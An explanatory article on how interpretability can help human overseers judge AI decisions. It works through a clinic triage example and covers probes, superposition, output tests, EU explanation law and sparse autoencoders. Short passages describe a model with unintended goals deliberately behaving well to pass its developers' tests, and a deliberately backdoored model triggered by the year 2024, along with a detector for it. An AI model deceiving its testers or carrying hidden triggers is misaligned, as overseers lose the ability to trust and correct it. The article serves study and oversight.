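# Explaining AI decisions to human overseers: which concepts a model encodes and how it computes with them

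## How a language model gets from a text to a decision

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns learned in training on a very large body of writing. Organisations also use these models to make or recommend decisions. Where the stakes are high, a person called the overseer may have the duty and the power to accept, question or overrule the result. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers a model computes between its input and its output to explain the output. It may help an overseer learn which concepts are present in those numbers and how the model combines those concepts to reach its answer.

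In an invented example, a clinic uses a language model to mark each message that patients send overnight as "urgent" or "routine". A nurse checks the marks in the morning and can overrule them. One patient writes, "I've had about 20 paracetamol since yesterday for my back. Can you give me something stronger?" The model marks this message "routine", but 20 tablets is well over the safe limit for that period. An overdose of paracetamol (Tylenol in the United States) can badly damage the liver while the patient still feels fairly well.

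The nurse could ask whether the model encoded the danger, and how whatever it encoded led to the "routine" mark. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a model can encode a concept and still reach its output without using it. Both questions concern the steps between the text and the mark, so it helps to follow the message through the model.

### From tokens to scores

Most current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Back" is probably one token and "paracetamol" several. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and then updates the list at each position in the text layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of these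 lists at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses lists of 4,096. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. Its 4,096 numbers define a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, much as two numbers define a point on a map, which is why researchers describe activations in terms of directions and angles.

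The layers work on these lists one after another. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it in. Elhage and colleagues call the running list the residual stream, and at any depth it is just a sum:

residual stream after layer L = embedding + everything that layers 1 to L have added

Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to all later ones, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

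Each layer makes two kinds of update. Its attention part moves information between positions, using several units called heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. To set the weights, the head computes a list of numbers called a "query" from the receiving position and another called a "key" from each candidate. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the results. This total is called a dot product, and a larger one gives a larger weight. A separate calculation determines what information the head moves. In the patient's message, a head could carry information about "20" forward to "paracetamol", but not from "paracetamol" back to "20", because no position has access to later ones.

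The feed-forward part, which researchers usually call the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a table of learned numbers to get a longer list, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies again to return to the original length:

update = W₂ · max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream at that position, and training fixes all the other quantities. Many recent models replace max with a smoother or more elaborate function, with a similar effect. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

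The max step lets a layer do more than add and rescale. Suppose that at "paracetamol" the stream holds "large number of tablets" with strength a and "painkiller" with strength b, each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The MLP can then add something like "overdose" to the stream, even though no word in the message means overdose. The model's computation consists of steps like this over dozens of layers, though real models may not carry them out this neatly.

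After the last layer, the model takes the residual stream at the final position, the only one with access to the whole text, and multiplies it by one more table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose "routine" scores 4.1 and "urgent" scores 2.1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so a lead of 2 gives "routine" odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88% if we ignore all other words. The nurse sees only the word "routine", not the computation that produced it.

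### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in a language model respond to more than one thing, so an observer can't reliably tell whether the model encoded the danger in this message by checking whether a single neuron fired. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. When it fires, there are at least four possible causes.

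It has become less clear since 2023 how serious this problem is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the units that researchers extract by training a second network on the model. At their strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as these units for having a single recognisable meaning, but over their full range they scored noticeably worse. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much of the apparent mixture of meanings in neurons comes from their generalising across patterns that are in fact related. A neuron's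 strongest activations may therefore well be interpretable, but its moderate ones are harder to interpret, and a concept that matters for a given message may not show up as an extreme value in one neuron.

### Concepts as directions

For an overseer's purposes, a concept is a property that a person can name, such as "this patient is in danger". Models may also use properties that nobody has named. A feature is anything in the activations that a method identifies as representing something. It may be a single neuron, but researchers more often look for a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list of activations.

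The idea behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, state it in two parts. The dot product of the activation with a concept's direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strongest version, an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its own strength:

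h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) derived directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" direction grew stronger just before the model's reply, and "calm" grew weaker. Since only the number changed, the "afraid" direction was tracking what the dose meant for the patient. This doesn't show that the model felt anything, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

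*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason why concepts would line up with directions. A neuron begins by taking a dot product, so if an earlier layer has stored a concept as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step. A more complicated format would take several steps.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form (all the features a model uses are directions) and a weak one (some are). The strong form is almost certainly false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, and success with one concept, layer or model doesn't guarantee success with the next. An overseer who fails to find a direction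 may also have looked for the wrong concept. The survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which researchers looked for directions that separate black stones from white ones and got only 62–75% accuracy. When they looked instead for directions that separate the stones of the player to move from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%.

### More concepts than dimensions

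A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that handles medicine, law, cookery and Korean presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose an activation has just two numbers and the model must store three concepts, each as an arrow of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle:

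- danger = (1, 0)
- medication = (−0.5, 0.87)
- child = (−0.5, −0.87)

A message can be stored as the sum of the vectors for the concepts it contains. A concept can then be read back by taking the dot product of that sum with the concept's vector.

| Concepts in the message | Activation | Reading for danger | Reading for medication | Reading for child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| danger | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
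| danger, medication | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| danger, medication, child | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only danger is present, the other two readings should be zero but are −0.5, an error called interference. It does no harm here, because an MLP sets negative values to zero, which gives exactly 1, 0, 0. When two concepts are present, both are read at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as for a message containing none of them. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. Neither of the activation's two numbers represents a single concept. The first is positive for danger and negative for both of the others, so someone inspecting it alone would see the same kind of mixture as in a polysemantic neuron.

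Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, they stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

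Larger spaces can store far more concepts than they have dimensions if few of the concepts are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k out of m concepts are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all of them and read each one back with a dot product. That number doubles when m is squared and quadruples when k is doubled. They also proved that nearly that many dimensions are necessary.

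That is a theorem about what is possible. Whether large language models use superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. In a simple example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the average prediction error (measured by cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires in two, the error is about 0.7. Training to predict the next word therefore favours a neuron that responds to two situations, even without superposition. With or without superposition, someone trying to read the model may find that the meaningful unit is a pattern spread over many neurons.

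### Changing the numbers and watching the answer

As well as observing activations, researchers can change them during a run to see how the output changes. Such a change is called an intervention. For the paracetamol message, a researcher could run the model normally, then run it again on the same text while adding the "danger" direction to the residual stream at some layer, and compare the scores for "urgent" and "routine" between the two runs. Everything else is identical, so any difference in the scores comes from the intervention.

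Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion directions affect a model's choices. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and rated each activity by how often it won, using the Elo scale used in chess. Then they repeated the choices, adding the "blissful" direction at the words describing only half of the activities. Those activities gained 212 points on average. When the researchers added the "hostile" direction instead, the same activities lost an average of 303 points.

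A model's developers can record every activation, alter any of them and repeat the run as often as they like. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this degree of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". Nobody can do the same with the nurse, who can read a message for the first time only once. Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of a patient who is awake, but they reach only a few places, for medical reasons, and they cannot restore the brain to its earlier state and repeat the same moment.

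Even with access, the result can be hard to interpret, and the three arrows show one reason. Suppose the activation for a message holds only medication, (−0.5, 0.87), and a researcher adds the danger arrow at double strength to see whether the mark changes. The activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), which raises the danger reading to 1.5 but also lowers the medication reading from 1 to 0. If the mark flips to "urgent", the researcher still has to work out whether the added danger or the missing medication caused it. In thousands of dimensions, two directions usually overlap far less, but adding one can disturb many more of the others.

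## What an explanation must show an overseer

### What the nurse does with it

The nurse who finds the paracetamol message marked "routine" can accept the mark, overrule it, escalate it to a doctor or to the people who run the system, or ask the developers to correct the system. An explanation is useful if it helps the nurse choose, and each option requires somewhat different information.

Accepting the mark takes the most trust, because the nurse doesn't redo the work. The nurse needs the model to have based the mark on suitable grounds, such as the patient's symptoms, without ignoring anything important. An explanation that named one good ground and left out a bad one would mislead the nurse. To support acceptance, an explanation must be largely what researchers call faithful, meaning it matches what the model did, and complete, meaning it accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour.

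An overseer may not need an explanation to overrule a model. Any nurse who reads "about 20 paracetamol since yesterday" will know that the mark is wrong. An explanation helps when the nurse can't judge the case unaided, perhaps because the model was also given ten years of medical records that nobody has time to reread. If the explanation shows that the mark depended on an old blood test, and that a worse result would have reversed it, the nurse can check for a newer test.

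Whether to escalate depends on how many other cases the problem affects. Suppose the model would have marked the message "urgent" if the patient had written the word "overdose". The same fault then probably affects everyone who describes an overdose without using the word, and somebody should recheck the rest of the night's messages.

Developers need the most detail because they have to correct the model. Two models might both write "routine" for different reasons. One never combines "20" and "paracetamol" into anything like "overdose", so it lacks a concept that more medical text in training might supply. The other encodes "overdose" but gives more weight to the ordinary request about back pain, and more text about paracetamol might not help it.

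An overseer needs to know the grounds for the model's decision, whether changing those grounds would have changed the decision, and what the model ignored.

### The argument that encoding is not enough

Suppose a researcher finds the concept "danger" in the model's activations for a message that the model marked "urgent". It is tempting to treat that as the reason for the mark. The argument against doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

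1. To rely on a decision that they cannot check themselves, overseers need to know its grounds, meaning the properties of the case that the decision depended on.
2. A model encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from its activations, whatever the later layers do with it.
3. Later layers may give an encoded concept a large weight, a small weight or none, or may cancel it.
4. Two models can therefore encode the same concepts and base their decisions on different ones.
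5. So a list of encoded concepts, even a perfectly accurate one, does not tell overseers the grounds of a decision.

The second premise is a definition. The third follows from how a transformer works, since each later neuron or attention head responds only to the directions its learned weights pick out. A model trained on general text probably encodes many concepts that a given decision doesn't require, and researchers have found encoded concepts that made no difference to the output.

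The first premise is the most open to dispute, because nobody holds human experts to it. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why, or may later give a tidy reason that had little to do with the judgement. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's computation, but the premise requires less. A colleague can ask a nurse, "Would you have marked this urgent if the patient lived across town?" The answer is fallible, but the nurse has a licence, a track record and responsibility for the result. Hospitals rely on those safeguards partly because they cannot rerun the nurse's judgement with one fact changed. Developers can do that with a model, so it seems reasonable to ask them for stronger evidence than a nurse's answer. A fault in a model may also do more damage, since the same model could be sorting messages at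 hundreds of clinics.

How detailed the account should be depends on what it is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one correct division into parts, and argues that the useful division depends on the purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. For the nurse, an account in terms of symptoms and doses would be enough, without mentioning neurons.

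Encoding still matters, because a model can't base a decision on something it doesn't encode in any form. If the nurse had proof that the model didn't encode a concept, the nurse would know that the model hadn't used it. Such proof is hard to get, as the search for black and white stones in the Othello model showed.

### Two models that pass the same audit

To help judge the fourth premise, suppose the clinic is choosing between two triage models, and its software attaches the patient's postcode to every message. The clinic serves two districts. The north is mostly sheltered housing, where frail residents rarely write overnight unless something is badly wrong. The south is a student campus, where students mostly ask about prescriptions. Auditors draw 200 past messages at random and ask doctors to judge each one. The doctors find that all 40 messages from the north describe a real danger and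 none of the 160 from the south does.

Both models encode two concepts, each with the value 0 or 1: d for "this patient is in danger" and n for "this patient lives in the north". Each model then computes a lead, which is the score for "urgent" minus the score for "routine":

lead = (weight of d) × d + (weight of n) × n − 2

The symptom model gives d a weight of 4 and n a weight of 0, and the postcode model reverses these weights. As before, a lead of 2 in either direction means a probability of 88%.

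| Message | d | n | Symptom model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 audited messages from the north | 1 | 1 | +2, urgent | +2, urgent |
| 160 audited messages from the south | 0 | 0 | −2, routine | −2, routine |
| Paracetamol message, from a student | 1 | 0 | +2, urgent | −2, routine |
| Prescription query from the north | 0 | 1 | −2, routine | +2, urgent |

The models agree with the doctors, and with each other, on all 200 audited messages. They disagree only when danger and district don't coincide, as for the student who took the paracetamol. Any two weights that add up to more than 2 give the right mark on every audited message, so the audit can't distinguish these models from countless others. A model with weights of 2 and 2 would also pass, but it would give the paracetamol message a lead of 0, making the two marks equally likely.

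A larger audit could catch the difference only if it included the right messages. Suppose one message in 500 breaks the link between danger and district. A random audit of 200 messages has a 67% chance of containing none of them (0.998²⁰⁰). A clinic that gets 100 messages a night would get one about every five nights.

Now give the nurse a concept readout, meaning a report of which concepts a method finds in the activations. By construction, the readout is the same for both models on every message, inside the audit or outside it. For the paracetamol message it lists danger and no northern postcode, whichever model the clinic bought. No improvement in its accuracy would help, because the models differ only in the weights, and the readout contains no information about those. (A method that read the last layer might also pick up the decision itself, but the nurse already has that.)

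The readout is still of some use. When the postcode model marks the student's message "routine", a note that it also encoded danger gives the nurse a reason to read the message closely. But the readout can mislead the nurse when it agrees with the mark. If a northern patient describes chest pain and the model marks the message "urgent", the nurse sees "danger" next to "urgent" and naturally assumes that danger was the reason for the mark, although this model doesn't use danger to choose the mark.

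To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change something, for example by setting d to 0 in the activations on the paracetamol message. The symptom model's lead would then fall from +2 to −2, while the postcode model's would stay at −2.

### Testing the outputs instead

The auditors could have discovered the model's use of postcodes without access to its activations. They could have replaced the northern postcode in one message with a southern one and run the message again. The mark would have changed from "urgent" to "routine", although the symptoms were the same. This suggests that well-designed tests of outputs may be all an overseer needs.

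Williams and colleagues support a version of this view. They accept that many different algorithms can produce the same outputs on a task, so success at the task doesn't show which one a model uses. But they call the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods misleading at best. Studies of how a model behaves in edge cases, or of the pattern of its failures, can find evidence of a particular algorithm. Swapping the postcode is a small study of this kind. The original audit failed because it only counted correct answers on ordinary cases.

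Output tests also have limits. Someone must first suspect the postcode, and the edit must change what the tester thinks it changes. If students write differently from elderly patients, the model may infer the district from the writing style, so changing only the postcode might not change the mark.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss grounds that back each other up. Consider a third model, which marks a message "urgent" if the patient is in danger or lives in the north:

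lead = 4 × (the larger of d and n) − 2

It also passes the audit. Suppose a northern patient in danger has a lead of +2. Removing only the danger leaves the lead at +2 because of the postcode, and changing only the postcode leaves it at +2 because of the danger. A tester who made only these two changes could conclude that neither property mattered. Changing both at once reveals the dependence, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no properties, a tester can make 20 single changes but would need to try more than a million combinations to cover them all.

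In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model with goals its developers did not intend may deliberately behave well to pass their tests. They write that examining the model's internals avoids this problem in principle, because the algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ. But they judge that interpretability is still very far from providing the confidence such a check would need.

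For an ordinary triage model, output tests are probably the easiest way to settle a specific suspicion. Internal methods can help auditors form one. For example, a readout that listed "lives in the north" while the model was judging chest pain would have given the auditors a good reason to test the effect of swapping the postcode.

### When detecting a concept is enough

Some tasks don't require the grounds of a decision at all. Shah and colleagues separate concept discovery, which finds the concepts that a model's activations represent, from algorithm discovery, which works out the mechanisms that operate on them. The first step in finding an algorithm is typically to understand the concepts it uses, so they consider algorithm discovery "strictly harder". For six safety goals, they list which kind they expect to need:

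| Goal | Kind listed | What they add about algorithm discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight: helping people judge a model's outputs | Concept | May be important in nuanced cases |
| Monitoring a model in use | Mainly concept | Could make monitors more reliable |
| Evaluating whether a model has unintended goals | Mainly concept | May be needed to separate harmful concepts from harmless ones |
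| Checking whether written reasoning is faithful | Mainly concept | Could raise confidence that the right concept has been found |
| Debugging failures | Either | Likely to provide far more information |
| Red teaming: searching for inputs that make a model fail | Either | Probably more important than concept discovery |

The first row concerns oversight but lists only concepts. This is consistent with the argument from encoding, because that argument's first premise applied to decisions that overseers cannot check for themselves. Amplified oversight mostly means helping people rate large numbers of outputs, often so that developers can train the model on the ratings. Shah and colleagues suggest, for example, highlighting the claims in a model's reasoning that it is least confident about. A rater can then check those claims directly, without knowing how the model arrived at them. Similarly,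 when a readout flags danger in a message marked "routine", the nurse can read the message, so the flag only has to direct attention to it.

The goals for which Shah and colleagues expect more from algorithm discovery resemble the work of correcting a system. Debugging means finding out why a failure occurred, so that developers can fix its cause rather than the symptom. To debug the clinic's system, they must learn whether the concept "overdose" was missing, or present but outweighed.

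The list records expert judgement about what would be useful "given further progress", and its individual entries are not based on experiments. In a second list, Shah and colleagues rate how much confidence each existing technique offers. They give the main methods for finding concepts a low rating, partly because a standard probe (a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations) shows only a correlation. They give a medium rating to causal analysis of circuits (the parts of a model's computation that produce a given behaviour), which they describe as resource-intensive.

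### What European law requires

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation, and will later require that overseers be able to interpret what an AI system produces. The best-established right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which someone subject to a decision based solely on automated processing can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase covers.

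A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and reported a score that showed very good credit standing. The explanation was easy to understand, but it didn't fit the refusal.

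The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company can't refuse to give an explanation because the operations involved are complex. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

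The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. But a company can report how different data would change a result without examining the model's internals. If the postcode model made the decision alone, telling the student that a northern postcode would have made the message "urgent" would reveal its rule. The Vienna court that referred the case had appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule. With these, she could check the explanation she was given. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list as the standard.

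This GDPR right may not apply to the clinic in the example, because a decision isn't "solely" automated if a nurse really reviews each mark. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions that a human reviews, as long as they are based on the output of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, in a commentary on the article, expects its practical effect to be limited, because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these systems, which include credit scoring and emergency patient triage. A tool for sorting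 overnight messages might or might not count as emergency triage.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Under the same regulation, the Act will apply to high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this could put most current systems outside Article 86 for now.

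The same postponement covers the two articles that concern overseers most directly, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

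The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system. These powers match the nurse's options of accepting or overruling the output quite closely. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Neither these articles nor Article 86 mentions activations, weights or anything else inside a model. Article 14 comes closest, giving "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account. Under that wording, a provider could plausibly comply with clear instructions, test results and explanations based on changing the inputs. Technical standards may eventually be more specific, but they are late, and the EU gave this as one reason for the postponement.

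## When a concept is encoded in a model

We assumed the concept readout in the clinic example was accurate, but real readouts come from methods that can fail. The patient's message describes an overdose regardless of what the model encodes. The model encodes the danger if someone can read it from the activations, and an accurate readout shows only that. Showing that the model also uses the danger takes a separate test of whether changing it in the activations would change the mark.

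The line between what a message contains and what a model encodes is not very sharp. In the early layers, the activations still hold nearly all of the patient's words. A powerful enough program could read those words from the activations, apply its own medical knowledge and report "danger", even if the model had not recognized any danger. Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, in general, if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough program trained on enough examples can learn any task from them.

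Researchers restrict the probe they use to detect a concept in an activation, usually to a single weighted sum of the activation's numbers. If a probe this simple can find a concept, the next layer's neurons could also pick it out in one step.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

Researchers call a classifier with this restriction a linear probe. To build one for danger, a researcher collects messages that doctors have labelled as dangerous or harmless, runs each through the model, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and position. The model itself stays the same. The probe turns each activation into a probability of danger:

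p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a single number. The sum w · h + b is the probe's score, and a score of 0 means a probability of 50%. Training adjusts w and b in small steps, raising the probability for messages that the doctors called dangerous and lowering it for the others. A penalty on large weights helps prevent the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out messages, which were not used in training, and counts how many it gets right.

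Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with both the length and the danger of the message, and the second tracks its length. After training on four messages, the probe has w = (2, −2) and b = 0.

| Message | Activation | Probe score | Probability of danger | Difference-in-means score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, dangerous | (2, 1) | 2 | 88% | 4 |
| Long, dangerous | (4, 3) | 2 | 88% | 8 |
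| Short, harmless | (0, 1) | −2 | 12% | 0 |
| Long, harmless | (2, 3) | −2 | 12% | 4 |
| Held-out, dangerous | (3, 1.5) | 3 | 95% | 6 |
| Held-out, harmless | (3.5, 4) | −1 | 27% | 7 |

The probe gets both held-out messages right, though a real test would need hundreds.

The last column shows a simpler method that needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the dangerous training messages, which gives (3, 2), and those of the harmless ones, which gives (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference-in-means direction, (2, 0), and the dot product of an activation with this direction is its score. The method does badly here because length averages 2 in both groups. Length therefore doesn't affect the score, and a short dangerous message gets the same score as a long harmless one. The probe separates the two because training gave length a negative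 weight.

Difference-in-means has an advantage when examples are few. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen messages, a trained probe can separate the groups in many accidental ways. Difference-in-means is much less prone to this because it uses only the average of each group. Researchers also often use the resulting direction for interventions.

Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a model with a deliberately hidden fault. The model behaved normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. The detector used a direction in the model's activations, computed from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. It separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it at an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random one without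 it more than 99% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the detector's success does not show that the direction stands for "doing something dangerous".

### What a high score can hide

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it gets the embedding of "walk". It would also answer "verb" for "a long walk", where "walk" is a noun, so its accuracy would be weak evidence that the model encodes grammar.

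Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and a probe can succeed only by memorising a label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They reported these results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

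| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are similarly accurate, but the largest one learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

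Low selectivity does not prove that a probe memorised its answers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.48% on random labels. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the methods compared, but another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. One possible explanation is that a word's random label depends only on the word, and the activations encode which word it is. The control task would then measure how well a method can exploit word identity, not whether it did so on the real task.

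A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on activations from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into another run would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were using information besides position.

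Random labels would not reveal the problem in the clinic's audit, where danger and a northern postcode always occurred together in the 200 messages. A probe trained on those messages to detect danger might be detecting the postcode instead, and it would still be perfectly accurate on held-out messages from the same audit. To find out, the researcher needs messages like the student's, in which only one of the two is present.

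### Predicting activations from concepts

If two concepts overlap only partly, a researcher can separate their contributions by running the probe backwards. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call this an encoding probe. It takes a list of concepts as input and predicts the activation. The researcher fits it with the full list, then removes one concept and fits it again. If the predictions get worse, that concept accounted for something in the activations that the rest of the list could not. The measure is

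unexplained variance = squared error of the predictions / total variation of the activations

A value of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means no better than always predicting the average activation.

Shen and colleagues tried this on a speech model called wav2vec2. Ordinary probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%, after adjusting for how common each answer was. These percentages are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. The encoding probe measures both concepts on one scale, and it showed that the sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity, even though ordinary probes recovered identity more accurately. The two methods' results differed more in a version of the model that the researchers had trained further to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from its top layers, but removing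 the sounds from the encoding probe's list made almost no difference there. Removing the speaker's identity raised the unexplained variance nearly to 1.

For BERT, a text model from 2018, grammatical features improved the predictions even when the list already included features for the words themselves, so BERT's encoding of grammar is not just a by-product of its encoding of words.

These results depend on which concepts are on the list, and a concept may seem to contribute more simply because the researcher described it in more detail. A concept's share of the variation also doesn't measure its influence, since later layers could give a large weight to something that varies only a little. The method wouldn't solve the problem with the clinic's audit either, because if danger or the postcode were removed from the list, the other would replace it exactly.

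### Features that nobody named in advance

Probes find only the concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and people work out afterwards what the features mean. An encoder computes the strength z of each feature, and a decoder adds the features up to rebuild the activation:

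z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The reconstruction term, |h − ĥ|², is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, scaled by λ. Without this penalty, the network could spread each activation over thousands of features, and individual features might not mean anything. Many recent designs drop the penalty and instead keep only the strongest features. (Transcoders apply the same idea to what a layer computes, rather than to a fixed activation.) SAE dictionaries can be very large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Meta's Llama-3-8B, with 80 to 320 active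 at a time.

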